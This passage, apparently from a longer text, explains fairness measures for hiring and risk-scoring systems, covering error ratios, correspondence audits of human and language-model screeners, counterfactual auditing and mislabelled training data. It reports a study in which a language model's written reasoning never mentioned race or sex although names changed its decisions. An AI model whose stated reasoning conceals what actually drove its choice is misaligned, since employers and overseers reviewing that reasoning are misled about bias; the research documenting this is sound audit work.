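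The ratios can differ even when the court weighs the errors identically, which weakens this argument. ProPublica's analysis applied one COMPAS cut-off to everyone, and the ratios differed because more Black defendants scored above it. Hellman allows for this by concluding only that differing ratios are grounds for suspicion, which can turn out to be wrong. They are therefore a reason to investigate, much as a gap in selection rates is for those who treat parity as a presumption.

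Hellman's ratio also conflicts less with predictive value than the separate error rates do. Rearranging the definitions gives

false positives / false negatives = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR/(1 − TPR)

For a given PPV and TPR, the error ratio does not depend on the base rate. The screener with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups makes ten errors of each kind in A and six of each kind in B, so the ratio is 1 in both, even though the FPRs are 0.20 and 0.086. An employer could therefore equalise the PPV, the TPR and the error ratio whatever the base rates, and only the FPRs would differ.

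### Nearly equal rates

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but an auditor will usually accept small differences. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem doesn't establish how near these must be in practice, and the margins can be wide.

A good screener for the running example might hire 45 qualified and five unqualified people from A, and 27 qualified and four unqualified people from B. The TPR is 0.90 in both groups, the FPRs are 0.10 and 0.057, and the predictive values are 0.90 and 0.87. The groups differ by less than five percentage points on every measure, although their base rates are 0.50 and 0.30. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) tested five real data sets and found many models whose error rates and predictive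 values were all nearly equal across groups, even with moderate differences in base rates.

COMPAS was right about 61 per cent of the people it classified as higher risk, and when errors are that common, a small change in one measure requires a large change in another. Chouldechova calculated that matching the FPRs while holding the predictive value for Black defendants at the white figure of 0.59 would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28 per cent. Matching the FPRs is much easier if the predictive values can differ. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their predictive value would, by the equation, be 0.70, 11 points above the white figure. A judge would then be treating a Black defendant with a 70 per cent chance of reoffending and a white defendant with a 59 per cent chance as equally risky.

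## Bias as different treatment of identical applicants

Comparing error rates requires a label for every applicant, including the people an employer rejected and never saw at work. Researchers can avoid needing these labels by inventing the applicants. In a paired audit, also called a correspondence audit, a researcher writes a CV, copies it and changes only a sign of group membership, usually the name. An employer or a program then evaluates both copies. If it passes one and rejects the other, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

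### Why identical applicants need no labels

By the gap identity, the outcome gap is the base-rate gap plus the difference in mean errors. The copies have the same qualifications, so the base-rate gap is zero and the outcome gap equals the difference in mean errors. The researcher can measure this gap without knowing how many of the invented applicants are qualified. People who define bias as unequal outcomes and people who define it as unequal error will therefore both test whether the outcome gap is zero.

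In the running example, the tilted screener selected 50 applicants from A and 20 from B, and 0.20 of the 0.30 gap in selection rates came from differences in the applicants' qualifications. Suppose the screener rejects every third qualified applicant with a B name and makes no other mistakes. An auditor sends it 100 CVs, 30 of them describing qualified people, once under A names and once under B names. It selects 30 of the A copies and 20 of the B copies. The gap in this audit is 0.10, which equals the difference between the screener's mean errors for the two groups.

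The auditor must still judge whether the changed detail is relevant to the job. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models on mirrored statements about work and found steady preferences, such as for female managers and for remote working. They call a preference a bias only if an outside norm forbids it. Equal-employment law provides a norm for sex and age, but nothing comparable exists for remote working. Employment gaps, another of their topics, are a harder case. Two CVs that differ only in a year out of work should be treated equally if the gap doesn't help predict job performance, but not if skills fade during it.

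Even for race and sex, the two definitions can give different results. A paired audit that changed only a defendant's sex would count Wisconsin's separate risk tools for men and women as biased, although the state uses them to avoid overstating women's risk. The two definitions are equivalent only if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the rest of the application.

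### Employers and invented applicants

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented CVs, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. CVs with white names received 50 per cent more calls. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white names had to send about 10 CVs to get one call, while those with African-American names had to send about 15. A white name brought as many extra calls as eight more years of experience.

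Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. Employers contacted roughly a quarter of the applicants, so the ratio of the two groups' contact rates was above 0.9 and would easily pass the four-fifths rule. In an ordinary pool, that ratio might reflect differences between applicants, but here the applicants did not differ.

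Employers might infer from a name that an applicant comes from a poorer family, in which case the audit would partly measure a preference about class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this, but the problem grows when the researcher changes something that reveals more than a name does. An audit also measures only the decision it tests, and only on the CVs the researcher wrote. The tilted screener's gap would have been 0.20 instead of 0.10 if 60 of the auditor's 100 CVs had described qualified people, and zero if none had.

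### Language models as screeners

Employers also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 of these models in June 2026. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models read one profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview.

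Only the pairs that received different answers affect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It passed only the white name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names

If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly, and the actual split is far more lopsided than chance would likely produce. Gao and colleagues say the gap is larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. But GPT-3.5's gap is about the same as the 2.1-point employer gap that Kline and colleagues give as their main result.

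None of the 13 later models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

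Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, perhaps because developers changed how they adjust a model's behaviour after initial training. The finding that later models show no gap in favour of white names is well supported, at least for this task, because those models come from eight developers. The claim about the older generation is based on GPT-3.5 alone.

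Names also affected decisions in ways that the average gap does not reflect. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it passed only the Black name in about 2,180 of them and only the white name in about 1,460. The model ran at a setting that always gives the same answer to the same text, so something about the particular names must have changed its answer in many pairs, often in the opposite direction to the overall gap.

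### Scores, prompts and pay

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 CVs with random work experience, education and skills instead of copying CVs, then assigned names at random. Any two groups therefore have the same qualifications on average, so the reference point for the score gap is zero. GPT-3.5 scored each CV from 0 to 100 for one of 20 entry-level jobs. The table gives each group's score relative to white men, after adjusting for the contents of the CVs.

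| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White names | +0.223 | 0 |
| Black minus white | +0.156 | −0.303 |

These differences are tiny on a scale of 100, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The researchers later extended the study to five models and published it in *PNAS Nexus*. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

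These experiments gave the models very little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the results hold with more realistic instructions. They changed the names on real information technology CVs and added one of four warnings against discrimination to every prompt. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With a description of Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

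Asking these commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting it made little difference. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer reading it would not have noticed the bias.

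Removing names from CVs may not help either. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni group, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. This finding is harder to interpret because colleges also differ in prestige and what they teach, so the applicants are no longer strictly identical. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible is that the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other data.

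*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 CVs. The models were asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and most of the models rated women as better qualified. But most also offered women lower pay. The gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest gap in any industry was 11 cents. An employer that audited only the hiring decision would have concluded that the models favoured women.

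Gerszberg and colleagues also propose measuring bias as the average of 1 − p over each pair of genders, where p is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. An unbiased model would score about 0.5 on average, because p-values fall roughly evenly between 0 and 1 when two groups truly do not differ. Gerszberg and colleagues mistakenly expect such a model to have a p-value near 1 and therefore a bias near 0.

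The measure also depends on the number of trials. Suppose a model hires 51 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men. With 1,000 trials of each, p is about 0.65 and the bias is 0.35. With 100,000 of each, p is nearly zero and the bias is almost exactly 1, the maximum, although the model treats people the same as before. A p-value helps to judge whether a gap is real, but the gap itself is a better measure of how large the bias is.

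### Why the audits disagree

Another group of studies found the opposite of most of these. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models in more than three million comparisons. The models turn each document into a list of numbers, and the closer a CV's numbers are to those of a job description, the higher the CV ranks. According to a University of Washington summary, the models favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent of the time.

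| Audit | What the models did | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no to an interview | White names ahead in GPT-3.5, Black names ahead or level in later models | Men ahead in GPT-3.5, women ahead or level in later models |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 scored CVs from 0 to 100 | Black women ahead of white women, Black men behind white men | Women ahead |
| Karvonen and Marks | Answered yes or no, given details of the employer | Black names ahead | Women ahead |
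| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hired, rated and set pay | Not tested | Women ahead in hiring, mostly behind in pay |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked CVs by similarity to a job description | White names ahead | Men ahead |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. After a chatbot has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further, partly to stop it from producing prejudiced answers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suggested that this later training overcorrected. Models that only measure similarity may have had less of this training, and would then stay closer to the patterns in the original text. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing the same model before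 and after the later training.

The model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit and women in An and colleagues'. The two teams used different CVs and asked for different kinds of answer. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding a few lines about the employer can create a gap of several points in a model that had none. An audit result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, so an employer that changes the instructions needs to run the audit again.

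### When a zero hides two gaps

The table of GPT-3.5's scores shows another reason for the disagreement. On average, Black names scored only 0.074 lower than white names, a difference that is barely detectable statistically. But Black women's names scored 0.156 higher than white women's, while Black men's names scored 0.303 lower than white men's. An audit that compared names only by race would have averaged these gaps together and found almost no difference.

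Gaps can cancel across jobs in the same way. Suppose an auditor sends a screener 1,000 pairs for each of two jobs.

| Job | A names selected | B names selected | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 400 | 440 | −4 points |
| Financial analyst | 440 | 400 | +4 points |
| Both | 840 | 840 | 0 |

The screener treats identical applicants differently for both jobs, but its average gap is zero. That average is also misleading about real applicants, who do not split evenly between the jobs as the auditor's CVs do. If 80 per cent of B's applicants want to be analysts, the screener's preferences lower the chances of B's applicants by 2.4 points on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4.

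Kline and colleagues detected no significant gap between male and female names overall, but the gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If company gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, about a third of companies favour men or women by more than 2.7 points. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten language models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in healthcare.

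Someone who wants the average applicant to be treated fairly across the whole labour market might accept an average gap of zero, even if gaps in opposite directions cancel out. But a man turned down for a nursing job gains nothing from another employer's preference for men, so most people who object to different treatment will want no gap in any job. An auditor can report the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, alongside the ordinary average. In the example, the two figures would be 4 points and 0.

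### The average candidate or the advantaged group

Every audit so far compares one group with another. The gap between groups doesn't show which of two identical applicants received the wrong result, and an employer needs to know this to correct individual decisions. If applicants with A names score 75 and identical applicants with B names score 65, the screener may be adding ten points to A, subtracting ten from B, or doing some of each.

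Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method that audits one decision at a time. The auditor takes a candidate's details, changes the group-related ones to a common baseline, and scores the candidate again. The bias in that decision is

shift = actual score − score at the baseline

Barach sets the baseline to the advantaged group, which the method identifies as the one with the higher rate of favourable decisions. The baseline could instead be the average candidate, and this choice determines whose decisions the audit flags.

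Suppose a screener adds ten points to the score of every applicant with an A name and passes everyone who scores 70 or more. The pool has equal numbers of applicants from A and B. In the table, "merit" is an applicant's score without the extra points.

| Baseline | Points everyone gets | Shift for A | Shift for B | A applicants passed wrongly | B applicants rejected wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
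| Advantaged group (A) | 10 | 0 | −10 | None | Merit 60 to 69 |
| Average candidate | 5 | +5 | −5 | Merit 60 to 64 | Merit 65 to 69 |
| Disadvantaged group (B) | 0 | +10 | 0 | Merit 60 to 69 | None |

The groups' shifts differ by ten points in every row, because the baseline cancels when one shift is subtracted from the other. The choice of baseline therefore does not affect whether the screener is biased between groups, or by how much. But an applicant from B with a merit of 62 has a complaint under the first baseline and none under the other two.

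Barach prefers the advantaged group as the baseline because, with an average baseline, a decision that used no group information might still show a shift. This cannot happen under Barach's own formula, because if the screener gives no weight to the group-related details, changing them does not affect the score and the shift is zero. A better argument against the average is that it depends on who applies. If A made up 80 per cent of the pool, the average candidate would get eight extra points, and the shifts would become +2 for A and −8 for B, even though the screener had not changed.

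The advantaged-group baseline also has a drawback, because it treats the favoured group's scores as correct. If A's extra ten points overrate its applicants, giving the same points to everyone would pass more people who cannot do the job. An auditor would need the ground truth to know whether A's applicants are overrated. The label "advantaged" may also be hard to apply to language models that favour Black and female names, since employers have not historically favoured those groups.

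Barach tested the method on a standard data set of American incomes. On average, the privileged group scored 7.5 points above the baseline and the disadvantaged group 8.0 points below it. These figures are surprising, since members of the privileged group should score close to zero when their own group is the baseline, unless another attribute such as age adds points. They look more like shifts from an average. The method's practical appeal is that it directs reviewers to individual cases. In the same data, reviewing 5 per cent of decisions found 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by the group-related details, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers chose cases by group. But some of that success arises because harmed candidates are defined by the same re-scoring that ranks the cases.

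A CV with no name is another possible baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared each named CV with a nameless copy. For an underqualified CV, one version of Google's Gemini scored the copies with Black, Hispanic and white names all lower than the nameless one. For two stronger CVs, one version of Anthropic's Claude scored all three higher. If a model lowers all three scores by the same amount, the gap between groups is zero, and only the comparison with the nameless copy reveals the error, which is equal for everyone, like the strict screener's.

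### Tools with no name to change

A paired audit would find nothing wrong with the software from pymetrics, whose games screened 4.2 million applications. The software scores applicants only on how they play, so two people who play identically get the same score whatever their race. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in many individual positions. If the software had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group in each of those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

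The company tries to remove such gaps from each model it builds, and had published audits in which the groups' overall rates were close enough to pass. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains how these audits differ from the study's results in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. She gives the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, and says this is roughly what they found. In the published figures, however, the gaps seem more diluted by positions without them than cancelled by gaps in the opposite direction. Black applicants had a lower rate overall as well as in the affected positions, while white applicants faced adverse impact in only about 0.5 per cent of positions.

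Bana guesses that how people play acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pump up balloons, and someone close to poverty may sensibly be more cautious than someone who has never gone hungry. The researchers have no causal evidence for this.

The software is biased in the affected positions if bias means unequal outcomes, but not if it means treating identical applicants differently. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so it is unknown whether the software is biased relative to the ground truth.

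The study also points to an effect that an audit of one employer would miss. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the overall rate in the data, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the employers' decisions looked independent.

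A hiring process may be biased even when its screening tool is not, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026) traces real candidates through several stages of recruitment. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They showed little bias on their own, but when the recommendations favoured one race, their choices did too.

### Whether the screener picks the better applicant

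A screener that ignored the CVs and picked applicants by lottery would, on average, treat identical applicants the same, so a useless screener can pass a paired audit. To find out whether a screener can judge applicants, a researcher has to vary their qualifications as well as their names.

In a CV audit, the researcher decides which CVs are strong and which are weak. The labels are therefore known in advance, and the researcher can calculate true and false positive rates without following anyone into a job. Suppose a screener passes 80 per cent of strong CVs whatever the name, but passes 20 per cent of weak CVs with A names and 40 per cent of weak CVs with B names. An audit that used only strong CVs would miss this difference in false positive rates and find no bias.

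Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, include both kinds for this reason. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They invented 100 candidates for five jobs, some suitable and some not, and applied nine measures to a program that ranks them. Changes in score, shortlisting, and true and false positive rates were all within tolerance. Measures of ranking quality and of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results, one of which involved the neutral CVs, which carried no sign of group. So some of the movement that an auditor might blame on bias is ordinary instability.

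In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether four language models could tell better CVs from worse ones. They wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs with known differences in qualifications, and 15 experts in the fields checked that the order was right. They asked the models to judge the CVs in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected the differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. One reason is that two candidates who deserve 75 and 90 will both pass at a cut-off of 70.

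When the models compared two candidates directly, the order of the CVs significantly changed which one they chose. An auditor who always put names from one group first could mistake this for a preference between groups, so an audit has to present each pair in both orders. Roy and colleagues found little or no difference by name, including between Indian surnames associated with different castes. This result is more informative than it would be from a screener that could not tell good CVs from bad ones, because the models responded to qualifications, at least when giving scores.

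In a simpler check, Wilson and Caliskan found that CVs from the same occupation as the job description scored 0.0437 higher in similarity than CVs from other occupations. This shows that the models can distinguish between occupations, but not that they can identify the better candidates within one.

Varying the quality of CVs can also reveal a form of unequal treatment that a single CV would miss. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out stronger and weaker CVs and found that a stronger CV increased calls more for white names than for African-American names, so the racial gap was wider among stronger CVs. Wang and Wu found that in eight of the ten language models they tested, the gap between men and women stayed the same whatever the content of the CV.

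In all these experiments, a "better" applicant is one whose CV looks better to the researchers or their experts. Finding out whether that person would do the job better requires data on real employees. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the automated screening, including some it would have rejected, and see how they fare.

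## Whether the recorded truth can be trusted

Data on real employees can be wrong too. Someone has to judge who did the job well, and those judgments may be wrong more often for one group than for another. The running example has so far assumed that everyone agrees on who is qualified. Suppose instead that 40 of group B's 100 applicants can do the job, but the employer's records list only 30 of them as qualified. The records for group A, which has 50 qualified applicants, are correct.

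A screener that follows these records exactly selects 50 people from A and 30 from B. Its mean error is zero in both groups when measured against the labels, but for B it is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 when measured against the truth. An auditor using the same records would also find a true positive rate of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and a predictive value of 1 in both groups. More tests on the same labels would not reveal that the screener has turned away a quarter of B's qualified applicants.

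### Label error in the gap identity

A group's label error is its recorded base rate minus its true base rate, which here is 0 for A and −0.10 for B. If "measured error" means the mean error against the labels, a group's selection rate equals its true base rate plus its label error plus its measured error. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives a longer version of the gap identity:

outcome gap = (true base rate of A − true base rate of B) + (label error of A − label error of B) + (measured error of A − measured error of B)

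| Screener | Selected from A | Selected from B | Outcome gap | True base-rate gap | Difference in label error | Difference in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the records | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Follows the truth | 50 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Equal numbers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

An auditor who has only the records can see that the recorded base rates differ by 0.20, but cannot tell how much of that difference is real. This auditor would approve the screener that follows the records and conclude that the accurate one favours B by 0.10.

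In this version of the example, the accurate screener selects applicants from B at 0.8 times the rate of applicants from A, up from 0.6, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The equal-numbers screener makes no mistakes about B but still rejects ten qualified applicants from A.

### A stand-in for the truth

One common source of label error is a proxy, a quantity recorded because the ground truth is hard to observe. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to know who had the greatest health needs, but the program's developers had trained it to predict medical costs.

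The program had almost no bias when measured against costs. Care for Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 over the following year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Cost understated their needs because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

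The program did not use race, so removing race as an input could not have solved the problem, but changing the label made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those ranked in the top 3 per cent by the model trained on total cost, and 26.7 per cent of those ranked there by the model trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer confirmed the original bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works. A new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

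Doctors corrected only a little of the error. They saw the scores before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health among them.

Whether cost is a faulty label depends on what the programme is for. If its only purpose were to find expensive patients, cost would be the ground truth and the algorithm would be accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money is part of the purpose, but argue that such programmes mainly work by preventing sudden declines in health. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records. If Black patients see doctors less often, the real difference in health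 may be larger than the recorded one.

### A biased judge

Labels can also be someone's opinion. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to score CVs from a biased hiring manager's past scores. In the running example, a manager who marked down one in four of B's qualified people would reduce B's recorded number of qualified people from 40 to 30. Past decisions about whom to interview have the same problem. A program that learned from them would copy the racial gap that researchers found in correspondence audits.

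Such labels can also go out of date. Makhlouf and colleagues report that the admissions program at St George's learned from past rejections over poor English and stayed biased against applicants with certain birthplaces and addresses even after the English of non-native speakers had improved.

### People nobody observed

An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose a previous manager hired only qualified applicants, taking all 50 from A but just 30 of the 40 from B. If a program's designers count every rejected applicant as unqualified, B's recorded base rate is 0.30 instead of its true 0.40. If they leave out the rejected applicants, the recorded rate is 1.00 in both groups because everyone left in the data succeeded.

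In other cases, people are in the data because someone reported them. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose parents for checks on childcare benefits, and falsely accused thousands of them of fraud. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) note in *How to be fair?* that the model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people are quicker to report foreigners than Dutch nationals who do the same thing, the data will contain too many foreign offenders and too few Dutch ones. Arrests depend on where police look and whom they stop, so the arrest-based labels in the COMPAS dispute were also open to question.

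### Two assumptions about what nobody can see

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the traits that matter to a decision from their measurements. The "construct space" contains the traits a decision-maker would use if they were visible, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The "observed space" contains what the decision-maker can record, such as years of experience. An admissions office that cares about perseverance, for example, may have only applicants' answers to a questionnaire about it.

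Measurement errors that affect everyone alike make decisions less accurate without favouring a group. Friedler and colleagues use the term "structural bias" for measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. Nobody can observe the real traits directly, so a designer has to assume something about them. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under "what you see is what you get", a designer can treat people fairly by giving similar results to people with similar measurements. They also prove that, under "we're all equal", equal outcomes prevent discrimination between groups, however badly the measurements distort the differences between them.

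Friedler and colleagues add that if the groups really differ, imposing equal outcomes discriminates against the group that is better at the task. The equal-numbers screener does this to group A when the true numbers are 50 and 40.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, put a number on the cost. If a process selects both groups at the same rate, its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most

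1 − ½ × (true base-rate gap)

With 50 qualified applicants in A and 40 in B, accuracy under equal selection rates cannot exceed 0.95. The equal-numbers screener reaches this limit because it is right about 90 people in A and all 100 in B. Equal selection rates allow perfect accuracy only when the true gap is zero, so anyone who demands them because they would be more accurate is assuming that the groups do not differ at all.

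Equal error rates depend on the opposite assumption, that the labels are right. When an auditor checks the screener that follows the records against those same records, its error rates are identical in both groups, yet its outcome gap is 0.20, twice the true gap of 0.10. Yeom and Tschantz call this disparity amplification.

They consider both assumptions unlikely to hold in practice and propose a range of positions between them. A number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the recorded gap that is real, and the outcome gap should be no larger than α times the recorded gap. The table applies this to the recorded gap of 0.20.

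| Share of the recorded gap that is real (α) | Really qualified in B | Accurate outcome gap | B's selection rate divided by A's | Highest accuracy with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("we're all equal") | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.925 |
| 1 ("what you see is what you get") | 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

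This helps people state a disagreement over the right outcome gap, because each can name the value of α they are assuming, but it doesn't establish which value is correct.

### When an equality constraint repairs the data

Developers can train a model to make as few errors as possible on past records while obeying an equality constraint, such as equal selection rates. The constraint usually makes the model fit the records less well. If the records are wrong, though, the constrained model may be closer to the truth.

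Blum and Stangl worked out when this happens. A new pool of 100 applicants in each group illustrates their argument. Half of each group have strong CVs. In each group, 40 of the 50 people with strong CVs are qualified, as are ten of the 50 with weak CVs. Both groups therefore have a true base rate of 0.50, and the most accurate screener selects everyone with a strong CV.

Suppose a biased manager records half of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, regardless of their CVs. The records then list 20 of B's strong CVs as qualified and 30 as unqualified. A model that minimises errors on these records will reject everyone in B, because this produces 25 errors, while selecting the strong CVs produces 35.

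Requiring equal true positive rates prevents this. A model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in A as well, making 75 errors against the records across both groups. Selecting the strong CVs in both groups makes 55 errors and meets the requirement, because the model selects 40 of the 50 people in A whom the records list as qualified and 20 of the 25 in B, which is 80% in each group. The manager's mistakes removed the same share of qualified people from the strong CVs as from the weak ones, so they did not change this rate.

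The records might instead be missing half of B's qualified applicants altogether. The table shows how the accurate screener, which selects every strong CV, would look to an auditor in each case.

| Records the auditor uses | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correct | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 10 of 50 (0.20) |
| Group B, correct | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 10 of 50 (0.20) |
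| Group B, half of the qualified mislabelled | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 30 of 75 (0.40) |
| Group B, half of the qualified missing | 30 of 75 (0.40) | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 10 of 50 (0.20) |

B's true positive rate matches A's under both faults. Also requiring equal false positive rates would rule out the accurate screener when labels are wrong, and requiring equal selection rates would rule it out when people are missing. In the second case, a model could meet the requirement by also selecting about one in six of B's weak CVs. If that model screened all of B's applicants, it would select about 58 people from B and 50 from A, although the groups are equally qualified.

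Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal true positive rates recovers the most accurate screener even when both faults occur together. This holds, for instance, if B makes up at most a third of the population and the best possible screener is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. They also report that requiring equal selection rates fails under mislabelling, but the table does not support this. Mislabelling leaves every applicant in the data, so the accurate screener still selects half of each group. Favier and colleagues also find that equal selection rates work in this case.

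The theorem assumes that the groups have equal true base rates, which Blum and Stangl say may be unrealistic in some settings. It also assumes that the manager's mistakes fall evenly on B's qualified applicants. In the main example, B has 40 qualified applicants but only 30 on record. If the ten missing from the record all have foreign degrees, a model can learn to reject people with foreign degrees and still match the records exactly. Its true positive rate would then be 1 in both groups, so the constraint would not stop it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, but still requires the most accurate model to satisfy the equality constraint on the true data.

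### What happened in the experiments

Wick and colleagues had tested the idea on artificial data in *Unlocking fairness* (2019). They generated data in which the groups were equal, then corrupted the data in increasing amounts by mislabelling people or leaving some out. They trained six models and scored them on uncorrupted data. Favier and colleagues reanalysed the results and explain why penalising a model for unequal selection rates worked against mislabelling but not against missing people. When the data leave out some of one group's successful members, the correct model has an outcome gap on those data, as the accurate screener does in the last row of the table. Closing that gap therefore moves a model away from the correct one.

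One model in the experiment avoided the problem. Its developers penalised it for unequal selection rates on a separate, uncorrupted sample of people, which did not need labels. An employer could do something similar by measuring selection rates among all applicants, since it has their CVs even if it only knows how the people it hired performed.

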